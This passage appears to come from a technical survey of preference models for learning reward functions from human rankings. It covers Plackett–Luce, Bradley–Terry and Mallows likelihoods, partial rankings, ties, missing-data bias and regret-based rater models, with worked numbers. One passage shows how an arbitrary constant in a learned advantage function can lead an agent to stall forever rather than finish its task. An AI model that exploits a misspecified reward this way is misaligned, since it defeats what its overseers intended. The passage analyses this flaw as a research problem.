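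Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 10 to 500 rankings of four or nine items, each item described by three random features. Both estimators improved with more data, but the full-likelihood estimator had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger with nine items than with four.

One of their theorems seems to favor using all pairs, because its error bound for the full likelihood grows with the length of the ranking, while its bound for all pairs does not. They think this difference reflects a loose proof rather than a real disadvantage of the full likelihood.

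### How much a longer ranking adds

Counting pairs overstates how informative a long ranking is. In simulations by Khetan and Oh, the squared error was inversely proportional to the total number of separators, or recorded choices. A rater who picks the best of ten clips makes only one choice, though it yields nine pairwise results.

*Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) shows this for a learner that decides which items to show next. If raters name only the winner, the minimum number of questions needed to rank the items to a given accuracy does not depend on how many items each question shows. If raters also put their top m items in order, learning is m times as fast. So a researcher gains little by showing more clips at once unless the raters also rank more of them.

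In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) study a learner that repeatedly picks a set of actions, receives a full ranking of them and updates its reward function. They measure how much less reward the learner's final policy earns than the best policy. Earlier guarantees for this kind of problem got no better with longer rankings, and some got worse, even though a ranking contains more information than a pair.

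Their upper bound on the loss does shrink. With T rankings of K actions and a reward function with d weights, it is proportional to

d / √(T × K)

if we ignore logarithmic factors. Going from pairs to sets of eight therefore halves the bound, as would collecting four times as many pairs. They also prove that no method can guarantee a loss smaller than about d/(K√T), so the true benefit of longer rankings could be larger than their upper bound shows.

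The improvement depends on choosing good sets, since a ranking of eight nearly identical actions would be long but uninformative. The algorithm starts with the pair of actions whose comparison would be most informative, then adds actions one at a time as long as the average uncertainty about the set doesn't fall.

Lee and colleagues analyse both the Plackett–Luce loss and the all-pairs loss, and report that the pairwise version ran faster and performed better in practice. This doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues, who compare maximum likelihood estimates when there is a lot of data, whereas Lee and colleagues update their estimate a little after every comparison or choice. Updating with pairs takes more computation, but the pairwise version saves time when choosing the next set because it doesn't have to average over all the rankings a rater might give.

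These bounds don't account for the rater's time. For equally strong trajectories and a full Plackett–Luce fit, one ranking of K gives as much information as 2(K − H) independent comparisons, which is 3.8 for a ranking of four and 10.6 for a ranking of eight. If ranking eight clips takes a person more than about eleven times as long as comparing two, separate comparisons are a better use of that time. This is quite possible with video, because the rater has to remember the clips she has already watched. Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation to ask people about no more than seven options at once.

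### A direct comparison of the two losses

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* compares the Plackett–Luce and all-pairs losses under the same conditions. The researchers trained a simulated robot arm on three tasks from Meta-World, a standard set of manipulation problems. GPT-5.6 Luna, a vision-language model, ranked sets of three, four or five camera images by how close the task was to completion in each. One group of agents learned a reward function from these rankings with the Plackett–Luce likelihood. Another group learned from the same kind of rankings, broken into all their pairs, with every pair weighted equally.

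Each version ran five times with different random seeds, and the researchers tested each final agent on 20 attempts. The average success rates were:

| Task | Images per ranking | Plackett–Luce | All pairs | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 3 | 74% | 83% | 0.436 |
| Drawer Open | 4 | 86% | 84% | 0.883 |
| Drawer Open | 5 | 81% | 89% | 0.607 |
| Door Close | 3 | 40% | 44% | 0.836 |
| Door Close | 4 | 48% | 52% | 0.839 |
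| Door Close | 5 | 54% | 47% | 0.830 |
| Button Press | 3 | 22% | 36% | 0.307 |
| Button Press | 4 | 41% | 45% | 0.845 |
| Button Press | 5 | 26% | 7% | 0.045 |

The all-pairs method had a higher average than Plackett–Luce in six of the nine comparisons. The largest difference favoured Plackett–Luce, on Button Press with five images. Its p-value was 0.045, below the usual threshold of 0.05, but one such result in nine comparisons is not very surprising. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, the p-value rose to 0.405.

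The experiment is too small to show that the losses are equally good. On Door Close with four images, the five Plackett–Luce agents succeeded 50%, 10%, 100%, 80% and 0% of the time. With that much variation between seeds, even a large difference between the losses could go undetected. The 4% to 9% efficiency gain that the equal-strength formulas give for three to five items would be undetectable.

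The researchers claim in the abstract that in every task at least one Plackett–Luce list length matched or beat the other methods. That claim is generous, because Plackett–Luce had the highest average of any preference-based method only on Door Close. On Drawer Open its best result was 86%, against 92% for RL-VLM-F, an existing method that queries the vision-language model twice about each pair. On Button Press its best was 41%, against 45% for all pairs. Choosing the best of three list lengths after seeing the results also gives Plackett–Luce more chances to score well than a method with only one setting.

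They also point out that Plackett–Luce matched the oracle, an agent trained on the true reward, at 86% on Drawer Open. But the oracle had an unusually bad seed on that task. The oracle reached 100% on Door Close, where the best Plackett–Luce average was 54%, and 88% on Button Press, where the best Plackett–Luce average was 41%.

Longer rankings did not give consistently better results than single pairs either. A baseline that asked the vision-language model about four separate pairs per round reached 89%, 39% and 38% on the three tasks. The ranking methods also made four queries per round, but each query covered three to five images, which in theory provided more information.

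The choice of images may have mattered more than the choice of loss. In a side experiment on Drawer Open with one ranking of three images per round, the success rate with Plackett–Luce was 27% when the images were random and 93% when they showed different stages of the task. The experiment used only three seeds, but the result fits Lee and colleagues' emphasis on choosing informative sets.

The vision-language model ranked single frames, not trajectories or segments. The results don't test whether a reward model can recover the reward for each step from rankings of whole runs, in which one bad moment may outweigh many good ones. They also don't show how the two losses compare on human errors, which may be more or less correlated across the pairs in a ranking than the vision-language model's errors are.

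### Building the ranking from pairs

Some work on trajectories instead starts from pairs. Hwang, Lee and colleagues argue in *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that people find it hard to remember several trajectories at once. Their method, SeqRank, asks about two segments at a time and uses transitivity to infer more pairs from the answers.

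In the version of SeqRank that worked best, the rater compares each new segment with the best one so far. Suppose she prefers A to B, then D to A. SeqRank infers that she also prefers D to B, so two answers give three pairs. If she had preferred A to both B and D, SeqRank could not infer which of those two she prefers. For long sequences in random order, the method produces about two pairs for each answer.

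Hwang and colleagues report that their method improved on ordinary pairwise comparison by an average of 29.0% in reward on simulated locomotion tasks and 25.0% in success rate on Meta-World manipulation tasks. They also report gains with human raters and on a real robot arm.

The theory behind SeqRank assumes a rater who always prefers the segment with the higher return, so every inferred pair is correct. If the rater makes a mistake, SeqRank can infer more wrong pairs from it. Suppose D is the worst of four segments, and the rater correctly prefers A to B and A to C but then mistakenly prefers D to A. SeqRank infers that D is also preferred to B and C, so one wrong answer produces three wrong pairs.

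The inferred pairs also contain no new information about the rater. In Thomas Jech's argument for Bradley–Terry, for example, the inferred results for A against C have the correct odds, but they follow entirely from the answers about A–B and B–C. A standard error that counts the inferred pair as a third observation would be too small, and the same problem arises when a researcher breaks a full ranking into pairs. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and prove that the reward model's error on new data converges despite it. Their bound accounts for how many pairs are linked to each other.

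Choi, Jung and Ahn (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation For Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, also build a ranked list of trajectories, but mainly to learn how strong the preferences are. A single answer that A beats B doesn't show how large the gap is. If the list places C between A and B, the gap between A and B must be larger than the gap between A and C.

*ResponseRank* takes several pairs that a rater has already judged, sorts them from strongest to weakest preference (using response times, for example), and fits Plackett–Luce to that order. Each item in the ranking is therefore a pair, and its "utility" is the gap between the utilities of its two options. The method also adds an artificial item with a fixed score of zero at the bottom of every list, so the likelihood penalizes negative gaps, which would put a comparison below that item. Without the artificial item,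 the model could learn which gaps are larger without learning which option the rater preferred in each pair.

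## Top-k lists, ties and other incomplete rankings

Raters often give less than a full ranking. They may name only their two favourite runs, name only the worst, or call two runs equal. A model of full rankings can use any of these answers by adding the probabilities of all the full rankings compatible with it. Bradley–Terry assigns probabilities only to pairwise comparisons, so a researcher can give it only the pairs whose order the answer determines.

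### Lists of favourites

Plackett–Luce needs no sum for a top-k list, because the product stops after k stages. A rater who sees all four runs and answers "A, then B" makes two choices, with probability

8/15 × 4/7 = 32/105, or about 0.305

Adding the probabilities of the two compatible rankings, ABCD (64/315) and ABDC (32/315), gives the same probability. C and D are not in the list, but their strengths are in the denominators, so the list is still evidence against them. A run that appears in nobody's list never wins a choice, so its maximum likelihood utility is minus infinity.

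Han and Xu show that the standard errors shrink as raters rank more places, but their formula for those errors gets expensive. For a set of M items with the top y in order, the number of terms is M!/(M − y)!. A top-3 list of 14 horses needs 2,184 terms and a full ranking about 87 billion, so they did not use the full-ranking estimator on their racing data. (The estimates themselves are cheap, and the curvature of the log-likelihood gives approximate standard errors without this sum.)

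The researcher also has to know which runs the rater saw. The ranking "A, then B" has probability 0.305 if the rater saw all four runs, but 2/3 if the rater saw only A and B. Turner and colleagues found in 2019 that most software accepts only one of these two kinds of data. Their own package and choix accept complete rankings of subsets, while PLMIX, ROlogit and mixedMem accept top-k lists.

### Worst runs and unordered groups

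If the rater works from the top and reports only that D is worst, Plackett–Luce has no short product to offer. Six full rankings end in D, and their probabilities add up to 0.600. The number of compatible rankings grows very quickly:

| Trajectories shown | Only the worst known | Best and worst known, the rest unordered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 8 | 5,040 | 720 |
| 12 | 39,916,800 | 3,628,800 |
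| 20 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 6.4 × 10¹⁵ |

Software that lists every completion of a partial ranking soon becomes unusable as the number of items grows. Turner and colleagues mention prefmod, a package for the Mallows–Bradley–Terry model whose documentation suggests a maximum of about eight items for partial rankings.

For Plackett–Luce there are shortcuts. In the race version of the model, D comes last if every other runner finishes before D does, which gives a single integral over D's finishing time t:

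P(D last) = ∫ s_D exp(−s_D t) × (product over the other runs i of [1 − exp(−s_i t)]) dt

The Plackett–Luce likelihood of a top-k list is a product with one factor per listed trajectory, so it doesn't require a sum over all the full rankings that fit the list. An unordered group in the middle of a ranking does require a sum over the group's possible orders. Each choice depends only on which trajectories remain, not on the order in which the others left, so a program can compute this sum using subsets instead of orders. A group of ten has 1,024 subsets but 3,628,800 orders. The log-likelihood is still concave in the utilities, so it has no local maxima that aren't global, and the difficulty is computing it. If raters remove the worst trajectory first, bottom-k lists have the short product and top-k lists need the sum.

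The Mallows model with the Kendall distance is easier to use here. Jiang and Nicholls (2024), in *Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference for Partial Orders with Ties from Rank Data*, write it as a sequence of choices, so the product for a top-k list can stop early, as in Plackett–Luce. Reversing the rankings doesn't change the Kendall distance, so bottom-k lists are just as simple. More generally, if an answer sorts the trajectories into levels, its probability is

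φ^(misordered pairs between levels) × (product of Z for each level) / Z for the whole set

where Z is the normalizing constant for a set of that size, and a level with one trajectory has Z = 1. With φ = 1/2, the answer "A best, D worst" has no misordered pairs between levels, so its probability is 3/2 divided by 315/64, or 0.305.

| Answer | Compatible rankings | Plackett–Luce, best first | Mallows, φ = 1/2 |
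|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 2 | 0.305 | 0.305 |
| B, then A | 2 | 0.194 | 0.152 |
| D worst | 6 | 0.600 | 0.533 |
| A best, D worst | 2 | 0.325 | 0.305 |
| A and B both above C and D | 4 | 0.499 | 0.457 |

The formula does not cover an answer such as "A above C, and B above D", which leaves several pairs unordered and does not sort the items into levels. Other distances generally have no such formula. *Riffled Independence for Efficient Inference with Partial Rankings* (2014) describes summing over compatible rankings as a central problem for earlier work that fitted Mallows models to partial data.

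### Raters who see different trajectories

When there are hundreds of trajectories, each rater sees only a few. Plackett–Luce can be fitted directly to these partial rankings because its probabilities for a subset don't depend on the other trajectories. The same likelihood can therefore include one rater's ranking of A, B and C and another's ranking of B and D.

*Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) calls this property context independence and points out that Mallows does not have it in general. Suppose full rankings of A, B, C and D follow a Mallows model with reference ranking A, B, C, D and φ = 1/2. If a researcher deletes B from every ranking, A is above C with probability 0.762 and C is above D with probability 0.667. But A and C are now adjacent in the reference ranking, as are C and D, so a Mallows model of these three runs would give both pairs the same probability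 for any φ.

If we deleted D instead, the order of A, B and C would still follow a Mallows model, because repeated insertion adds D last, without changing the order of the other three. By symmetry, the same holds for deleting A. The remaining items stop following a Mallows model only when the deletions leave a gap in the middle of the reference ranking, which usually happens when raters see random subsets.

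A researcher who fits Mallows to such data can still treat each list as a complete ranking of the items it names, rather than as a longer ranking with the absent items removed. Jiang and Nicholls do this for lists of bishops who witnessed English royal documents in the twelfth century. For 1131 to 1133 they have 21 lists covering 15 bishops, and no list names more than eight.

The choice can change the estimates considerably. Suppose 100 raters see only A and D, and 80 prefer A. The estimate of φ is 0.25 if the pair is treated as a complete set, and about 0.56 if it is treated as part of a ranking of all four runs. Treating the pair as complete implies that A against D is as hard to judge as A against B, which is implausible when only D brushes past someone. Treating it as part of a longer ranking avoids that problem, but the probability of the answer then depends on runs the rater never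 saw, and would change whenever the operator recorded a new run that belonged between A and D.

### Sampling the missing order

Liu and colleagues describe a way to fit Mallows to partial data without adding up all the compatible rankings. The method, which comes from *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model* (2014), treats each rater's full ranking as an unknown and alternates between two steps:

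1. Given the current reference ranking and dispersion, draw a full ranking for each rater that is compatible with her answer.
2. Given these full rankings, draw a new reference ranking and dispersion, as if every rater had ranked everything.

If the current reference ranking is ABCD and φ is 1/2, a rater's answer of "A, then B" is completed as ABCD with probability 2/3 and as ABDC with probability 1/3. Always choosing the more probable order would make the raters look more consistent than they are and make the estimate of φ too low. After many rounds, the share of rounds in which a given order was the reference ranking estimates its probability given the data.

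The draws in step 1 also predict how each person would have ranked the remaining items. Liu and colleagues tested this with 12 people who ranked 20 potatoes by weight, judging by eye. They cut each ranking to a top-k list of random length, about seven potatoes on average, and repeated this ten times. The model correctly predicted the next potato on a person's list 45% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. It assigned its predictions an average probability of 48%, so its confidence was about right.

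In all ten repetitions, Mallows gave a shared order closer to the true weights than Plackett–Luce did. But the ten data sets all came from the same 12 rankings, so as evidence they are closer to one result than to ten independent ones. When the same rankings were split into pairs, Mallows also did better than Bradley–Terry if each person's data covered less than about 30% of the 190 pairs. With more pairs, the two models performed similarly.

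Pairwise preferences taken from one ranking cannot contradict each other, which suits this method. But someone who compares clips two at a time may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no full ranking is compatible with all three answers. *Sequential Rank and Preference Learning with the Bayesian Mallows Model* handles this with a parameter that allows for mistaken answers, and setting it to zero rules out contradictions.

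### Ties

A tie can mean that the rater sees a difference but can't tell which run is better, or that she considers the runs equally good. Turner and colleagues note that ROlogit treats ties in the first way and adds up the probabilities of the strict orders consistent with the tie. For a single pair, the two probabilities always add up to 1, so including the tie has the same effect as dropping it. In a longer ranking, the tied runs still count as above or below the others.

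Their PlackettLuce package treats a tie as a result in its own right, with a parameter δ for how common ties are. For two runs, the probability of a tie is

δ√(sᵢsⱼ) / (sᵢ + sⱼ + δ√(sᵢsⱼ))

Ties are most likely between equally strong runs, with probability δ/(2 + δ). In data on six brands of chocolate pudding, the fitted δ was about 0.75, so two equally good brands would tie about 27% of the time.

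Dropping "equal" answers makes utility gaps look larger. Suppose B's true utility is 0.69 higher than C's, and raters perceive each utility with the Gumbel noise that Bradley–Terry assumes. They answer "equal" whenever the two noisy utilities are less than 1 apart. Out of 1,000 raters, about 424 choose B, 155 choose C and 421 say "equal".

| Treatment of the 421 ties | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| Drop them | 1.00 |
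| Count half a win for each run | 0.55 |
| Fit δ to this pair | 1.00 |
| Ask for a forced choice instead | 0.69 |

The dropped answers are the ones in which the runs looked most alike, and those split fairly evenly between B and C, so the remaining answers are more one-sided. Counting ties as half-wins errs in the other direction because it treats the raters' slight leanings towards B as exactly balanced. A model that includes the threshold would recover the right gap, which is half the difference between the log-odds of the two shares (0.424 and 0.155).

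Dropping ties would also raise the gap between A and D from 2.08 to 2.83. All the gaps would grow by roughly 35% to 45%, so the main effect is on the scale, and the order of the runs wouldn't change. But if an operator combines these answers with forced choices from other raters, the two datasets will give different sizes for every gap.

### When the missing answers depend on the ranking

All these likelihoods assume that the pattern of missing data gives no further information about the missing items. Han and Xu, for example, assume that neither the size of a set nor the number of places a rater fills depends on the utilities. If each rater gets a random set and a fixed k, the assumption holds by design.

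Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso (2017), in *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data*, study data in which an item's rank affects whether it is observed. In their extreme example, one item appears in the data only when it comes last. That item will look bad however good it is, and more data will not correct the error. They then consider a milder process, rank-dependent coarsening, which includes top-k lists. The rater forms a full ranking, and the researcher sees only the items in certain positions, whatever those items are.

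The harm comes from ignoring the process. Suppose raters rank all four runs, the researcher records the top two, and then fits them as if each rater had seen only that pair:

| Pair | True share for the better run | Share in the recorded pairs | True gap | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.667 | 0.611 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| B–C | 0.667 | 0.542 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| C–D | 0.667 | 0.519 | 0.69 | 0.07 |

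The data leave out a larger share of A's wins over B than of B's wins over A, as also happens when a researcher keeps only neighbouring pairs from each ranking. The top-k likelihood avoids this bias because it includes the unlisted runs in the denominators.

A test of fit would not detect the mistake. The recorded odds are 11/7 for A over B, 13/11 for B over C and 13/7 for A over C, and the product of the first two is exactly the third, as Bradley–Terry requires. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues give an example of the same problem with strengths of 14, 5 and 1, where the strongest item beats the weakest in 76% of the recorded pairs instead of 93%. The odds in their example also multiply correctly (2.5 × 1.27 = 3.17), so the recorded shares fit a Bradley–Terry model with the wrong strengths, although they write that the shares no longer agree with a Plackett–Luce model.

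They prove, however, that if the full rankings follow Plackett–Luce, the better item of any pair still wins more than half of the recorded comparisons, whichever positions the researcher sees. Two methods that use only the order therefore recover the true ranking as the data grow. One counts how many rivals each item beats by a majority, and the other minimizes disagreements, as in the Kemeny ranking. For Bradley–Terry and most of the other methods they tried, simulations also supported recovery of the true ranking, but they had no general proof.

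This guarantee depends on Plackett–Luce. In their counterexample, 80% of raters rank the options ABC, 10% rank them BCA and 10% rank them CBA, but the researcher sees only the second and third places. Most raters put A first, so A is usually missing from the data. When A appears, it is last, so it loses every recorded comparison.

In their simulations, neighbouring positions were the hardest to learn from. Bradley–Terry did slightly better than the other methods on Plackett–Luce data but visibly worse on Mallows data, where counting majority wins was best. They also took one pair from each of the 5,000 sushi rankings. Pairs from random positions, which are equivalent to random pairs of items, gave better estimates than pairs from fixed positions. They compared each method's estimate with its own ranking from the complete data, so the results measure the error from selecting pairs, not whether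 the ranking was right.

Raters can cause the same problem by deciding for themselves when to stop. The top-k likelihood remains valid if a rater's decision depends only on the runs she has already listed. But if she stops because the remaining runs all look equally bad, her stopping point is evidence about them that the likelihood ignores. Discarding skipped comparisons can also inflate the estimated gaps between runs, as dropping ties does, if people mostly skip close pairs. Christiano and colleagues discarded pairs that their contractors said they could not compare.

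## Which property of a trajectory raters respond to

If each trajectory has its own free utility, the researcher doesn't need to specify why raters prefer one trajectory to another. But a reward function scores single steps, so the researcher must choose how to combine those scores into one number for a whole segment. Christiano and colleagues added them up, which assumes that raters respond to the return. Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce use the total as a utility, and Mallows can use it to set the reference ranking.

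If raters respond to something other than return, the fitted model treats their consistent choices as errors. Suppose raters never make a mistake by their own standard, but the segment they choose has a return 1 point higher in 70% of pairs and 1 point lower in the other 30%. The best Bradley–Terry fit then shrinks each gap from 1 to 0.85, just as it would for careless raters who judge by return and get 30% of the answers wrong.

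### Four candidate scores

The alternatives to return take account of what could happen after the segment ends or what the agent could have done instead. They need two more quantities. V\*(s) is the highest total reward that an agent can expect from state s onwards. Q\*(s, a) is the total it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. For a segment that starts in state s₀ and ends in state s_T, the four scores are:

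- return = Σ rₜ
- regret = Σ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)]
- change in expected return = Σ rₜ + V\*(s_T) − V\*(s₀)
- bootstrapped return = Σ rₜ + V(s_T)

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) proposed regret, which measures how far each decision falls short of the best one available. Less regret is better, so the model uses negative regret as the utility. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposed bootstrapped return. Its formula uses V rather than V\* because V is the rater's own estimate of future reward, which may be wrong.

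The change in expected return is the negative of regret when each action's outcome is certain, but the two differ when outcomes depend on chance. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action earns 0, while a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so taking it has zero regret even if it loses, and playing safe has a regret of 0.5. The change in expected return is +10.5 for a win, −0.5 for playing safe and −10.5 for a loss. A rater who judges decisions would therefore tend to prefer even a losing gamble to the safe action, unlike a rater who judges outcomes.

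All four scores predict the same preferences between complete runs if the runs start in the same state and involve no randomness, and the rater expects no reward after they end. The choice of score matters mainly for segments.

### Equal returns, different endings

Suppose the delivery robot is two minutes from its destination and can get there without a close pass. As before, each minute lowers utility by 0.69. Three one-minute clips start from this point. The robot drives towards the destination in clip F, stands still in clip G and drives away in clip H.

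All three clips have a return of −0.69. At the start, the best possible total is −1.39. After clip H the robot is three minutes away, so the best total it can still achieve is −0.69 − 2.08 = −2.77, and its regret is 1.39. Clip F has no regret. The logistic formula then gives these probabilities:

| Score | F (towards) | G (still) | H (away) | Probability of preferring F to H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
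| Return | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| Regret | 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| Change in expected return | 0 | −0.69 | −1.39 | 0.80 |
| Bootstrapped return, accurate V | −1.39 | −2.08 | −2.77 | 0.80 |

If 80 out of 100 raters choose F, a return model with the correct reward function still predicts that 50 will. Changing the penalty per minute doesn't change this prediction, because both clips last one minute.

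### A human study of return and regret

Knox and colleagues tested return and regret on people who judged a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ended the run. It lost 1 point for each move on ordinary road and 2 for each move on brick. It also gained a point for a coin and lost one for a roadblock. The researchers described the points as dollars and let participants drive the van before judging it, so that participants knew the true reward function.

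Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 raters. They fitted one scale factor for each model and measured the cross-entropy loss on held-out answers:

| Model | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 |
| Return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

In terms of probability, a loss of 0.62 means that the model gives the observed answers a geometric average of about 54%, and a loss of 0.57 means about 57%. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. (Zero loss was impossible, because the researchers counted an answer of "same" as half a preference for each segment, which costs any model at least 0.69.)

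A second, more direct test looked at pairs of segments with the same difference in return. People tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's prospects more. The rank correlation was at least 0.3 for the two return differences with enough data to test. This is good evidence that raters considered where the segment left the van. But each of the van's moves had only one possible outcome, so the study can't show whether people were judging the decisions or the expected results.

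The researchers also trained reward functions on subsets of the data. With about 18 to 90 preferences, regret led to near-optimal driving more often than return did. With about 180 or more, both always did, although regret usually still had a slightly higher average return.

### When raters have false beliefs

The regret model assumes that the rater knows the best possible behaviour. Marklund and Van Roy show how this assumption can lead to a wrong inference, using an example in which a robot has to reach treasure on a grid. The rater wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid at the left edge reappears on the right, near the treasure, so she prefers a segment that heads left. A regret-based learner that is given the true layout, and assumes she knows it too, infers that the left edge itself carries a large reward.

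With bootstrapped return, the learner can instead represent her false belief as a high V at the left edge and leave the reward there unchanged. The learner can distinguish a high V from a high reward using the data, because the bootstrapped return includes the reward at every step of a segment but V only at the end.

Marklund and Van Roy prove a general version of this result, assuming that a reward function can express the rater's preferences over complete futures and that she prefers one segment to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines after it. Under these assumptions, if a reward function and V together reproduce her preferences between segments, the reward function matches her goals. But the proof also requires that, in the future she imagines, the starting state doesn't affect how much time the agent spends in each state in the long run. This excludes tasks in which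 one segment leads to permanent success and another to permanent failure.

Bootstrapped return also works if raters respond to return, because the learner can set V to zero everywhere. However, it requires learning a second function.

### Advantage mistaken for reward

In practice, reward functions are often flexible enough to hide the use of the wrong score. A neural network fitted to preferences between F and H can give more reward for driving towards the destination than for driving away, although both take the same amount of time. Marklund and Van Roy point out that the reward functions learned by Christiano and colleagues reflected anticipated future rewards.

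Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) showed in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that if raters respond to regret and the researcher fits a return model, the model learns a per-step function that approximates the optimal advantage, A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), which is the negative of the step's regret. From the robot's starting point, the optimal advantage is 0 for driving towards the destination, −0.69 for standing still and −1.39 for driving away.

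An agent that treats the exact advantage as its reward still learns to take a best action in every state, because best actions score 0 and all others score less. Learning may also be faster, because each reward immediately indicates whether the step was good. In simulations, agents learned faster from an estimated advantage function than from the true reward. This may explain why return models have worked so well despite describing human preferences poorly.

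Preferences between segments of equal length don't determine the constant in the learned function. If the fit adds 1 to every step, standing still earns 0.31 a minute, so an agent that maximizes its total can do better by waiting forever than by delivering the parcel. More generally, the agent has a reason never to finish if some loop that returns it to the same state has a positive total. If every loop has a negative total, it has a reason to finish even when the task requires it to continue.

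Knox and colleagues compared agents that maximized total learned advantage with agents that took the action with the highest learned advantage in each state. Performance differed in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and the sign of the best loop's total predicted the better agent in 73 of them. Taking the highest-scoring action avoids the problem because adding a constant to every score doesn't change which action scores highest. Another remedy is to treat a finished run as continuing with steps that earn zero, and to include some of those steps in the segments. This discourages an arbitrary constant but doesn't rule it out.

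An advantage function depends on the environment as well as the rater's goals. If someone locks the robot's usual door, the old advantages still favour driving towards it. A reward function for time and close passes would still be valid, and the robot could use it to plan another route.

### Teaching raters to use a chosen score

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's answers fit the model, using a similar driving game. They tested three methods:

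- Showing raters each segment's return or regret. This isn't possible in ordinary use, where nobody knows the reward function.
- Training raters to calculate one of the scores, with practice and feedback. A follow-up trained them on the van and then asked about a spaceship with different rewards.
- Changing the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" The return version asked about "better immediate outcomes" and the regret version about "better decision-making". A follow-up added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit.

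The percentages below show how often raters' answers matched the choice implied by the target score, without any allowance for noise:

| Method | Target score | Raters, treated/control | Control | Treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the score | Return | 39/42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Show the score | Regret | 43/42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Train | Return | 10/10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Train | Regret | 10/10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
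| Train, then change task | Return | 10/10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Train, then change task | Regret | 10/10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Change the question | Return | 9/9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Change the question | Regret | 9/9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Change the question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10/10 | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Change the question, with tunnels | Regret | 10/10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |

Showing raters a score or teaching it to them had a large effect on how often their answers agreed with it, especially for return. Changing the question had a significant effect on agreement only for return. In every experiment without tunnels, the control group's answers matched regret more often than return, by 7 to 15 percentage points. This supports the earlier human study, although the two studies share several authors and use similar games.

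The smaller experiments provide weaker evidence than their p-values suggest. The tests treat every answer as independent, even though each rater gave about 50 of them. In the training experiment, the researchers also excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group, 9 of 19 from the return group and only 1 of 11 from the regret group for poor comprehension or inattention, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

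One objection is that these methods change the rater instead of correcting the model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that the methods change how people express their goals but not the goals themselves. The experiments can't fully test that claim, because the researchers taught everyone the reward function in advance. The researchers also asked trained raters how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 6.3 for regret but only 4.2 for return, so many answers in the return group came from raters following a rule they only partly accepted.

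The objection is weaker when the instruction only clarifies the question. A rater told to "judge only what happens in this clip" knows what to report but still decides how bad a close pass is. An instruction that also fixed the value of a close pass would remove the information the researcher wants. Even the instruction to judge only the clip has a drawback, since a rater who ignores the future can't warn the researcher that the robot is about to hit someone.

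Training raters to use return made their answers fit the return model more closely, but reward functions learned from those answers performed poorly. The researchers think this was partly because the data had too few pairs in which one segment reached the destination early. Adding 50 artificial answers about such pairs improved the results.

### Replacing the score in a ranking model

The same scores work for rankings of several segments. In Plackett–Luce, the researcher only has to replace the return with negative regret. Clips F, G and H have equal returns, so using the return gives them equal strengths, and each of the six possible rankings has a probability of 1/6. Using negative regret gives them strengths in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, so the ranking FGH has a probability of 4/7 × 2/3, or 0.38. In Mallows, ranking the clips by return leaves all three tied, so there is no strict reference ranking,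 while ranking them by regret gives the order F, G, H.

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoid calculating regret separately. They use a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied as well as for earning reward. In that setting, the optimal advantage of an action equals α log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability that the best policy takes action a in state s, and α controls how much variety counts. The score of a segment is therefore

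u = Σ γᵗ α log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where γ is the discount factor, which gives later steps less weight if it is below 1. Training adjusts the policy directly until its scores explain the preferences, with no reward function in between.

If α = 1 and a policy drives towards the destination with probability 4/7, stands still with probability 2/7 and drives away with probability 1/7, the three clips have the same 4 : 2 : 1 strengths as before. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the fit can't add an arbitrary constant to every action.

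For rankings, Hejna and colleagues put these scores into Plackett–Luce, which gives a loss of the same form as InfoNCE from representation learning. They prove that the pairwise version recovers the best policy from unlimited preferences that follow the regret model. With limited data, many policies can fit the preferences equally well, including some that favour actions absent from the recordings.

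### How segment length changes the score

A summed reward depends on how long the segment lasts. Suppose raters compare clip F with a two-minute clip in which the robot drives to its destination. The returns are −0.69 and −1.39, so the return model gives a probability of 2/3 that raters prefer clip F. Both clips show perfect driving, so the regret model gives 1/2. Bootstrapped return with an accurate V also gives 1/2, because V at the end of clip F includes the reward for the remaining minute of driving.

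Length also affects how reliable raters are under the return model. If one robot earns 0.69 more reward per minute than another, the model predicts that raters will prefer it 67% of the time after one-minute clips, 80% after two-minute clips and 89% after three-minute clips. Real raters may not improve at that rate, particularly if they forget the start of a long clip. Dividing the return by the length would remove this effect, but it would also give runs A and B the same score. Both average a reward of −0.69 per minute, and B is worse only because it takes longer.

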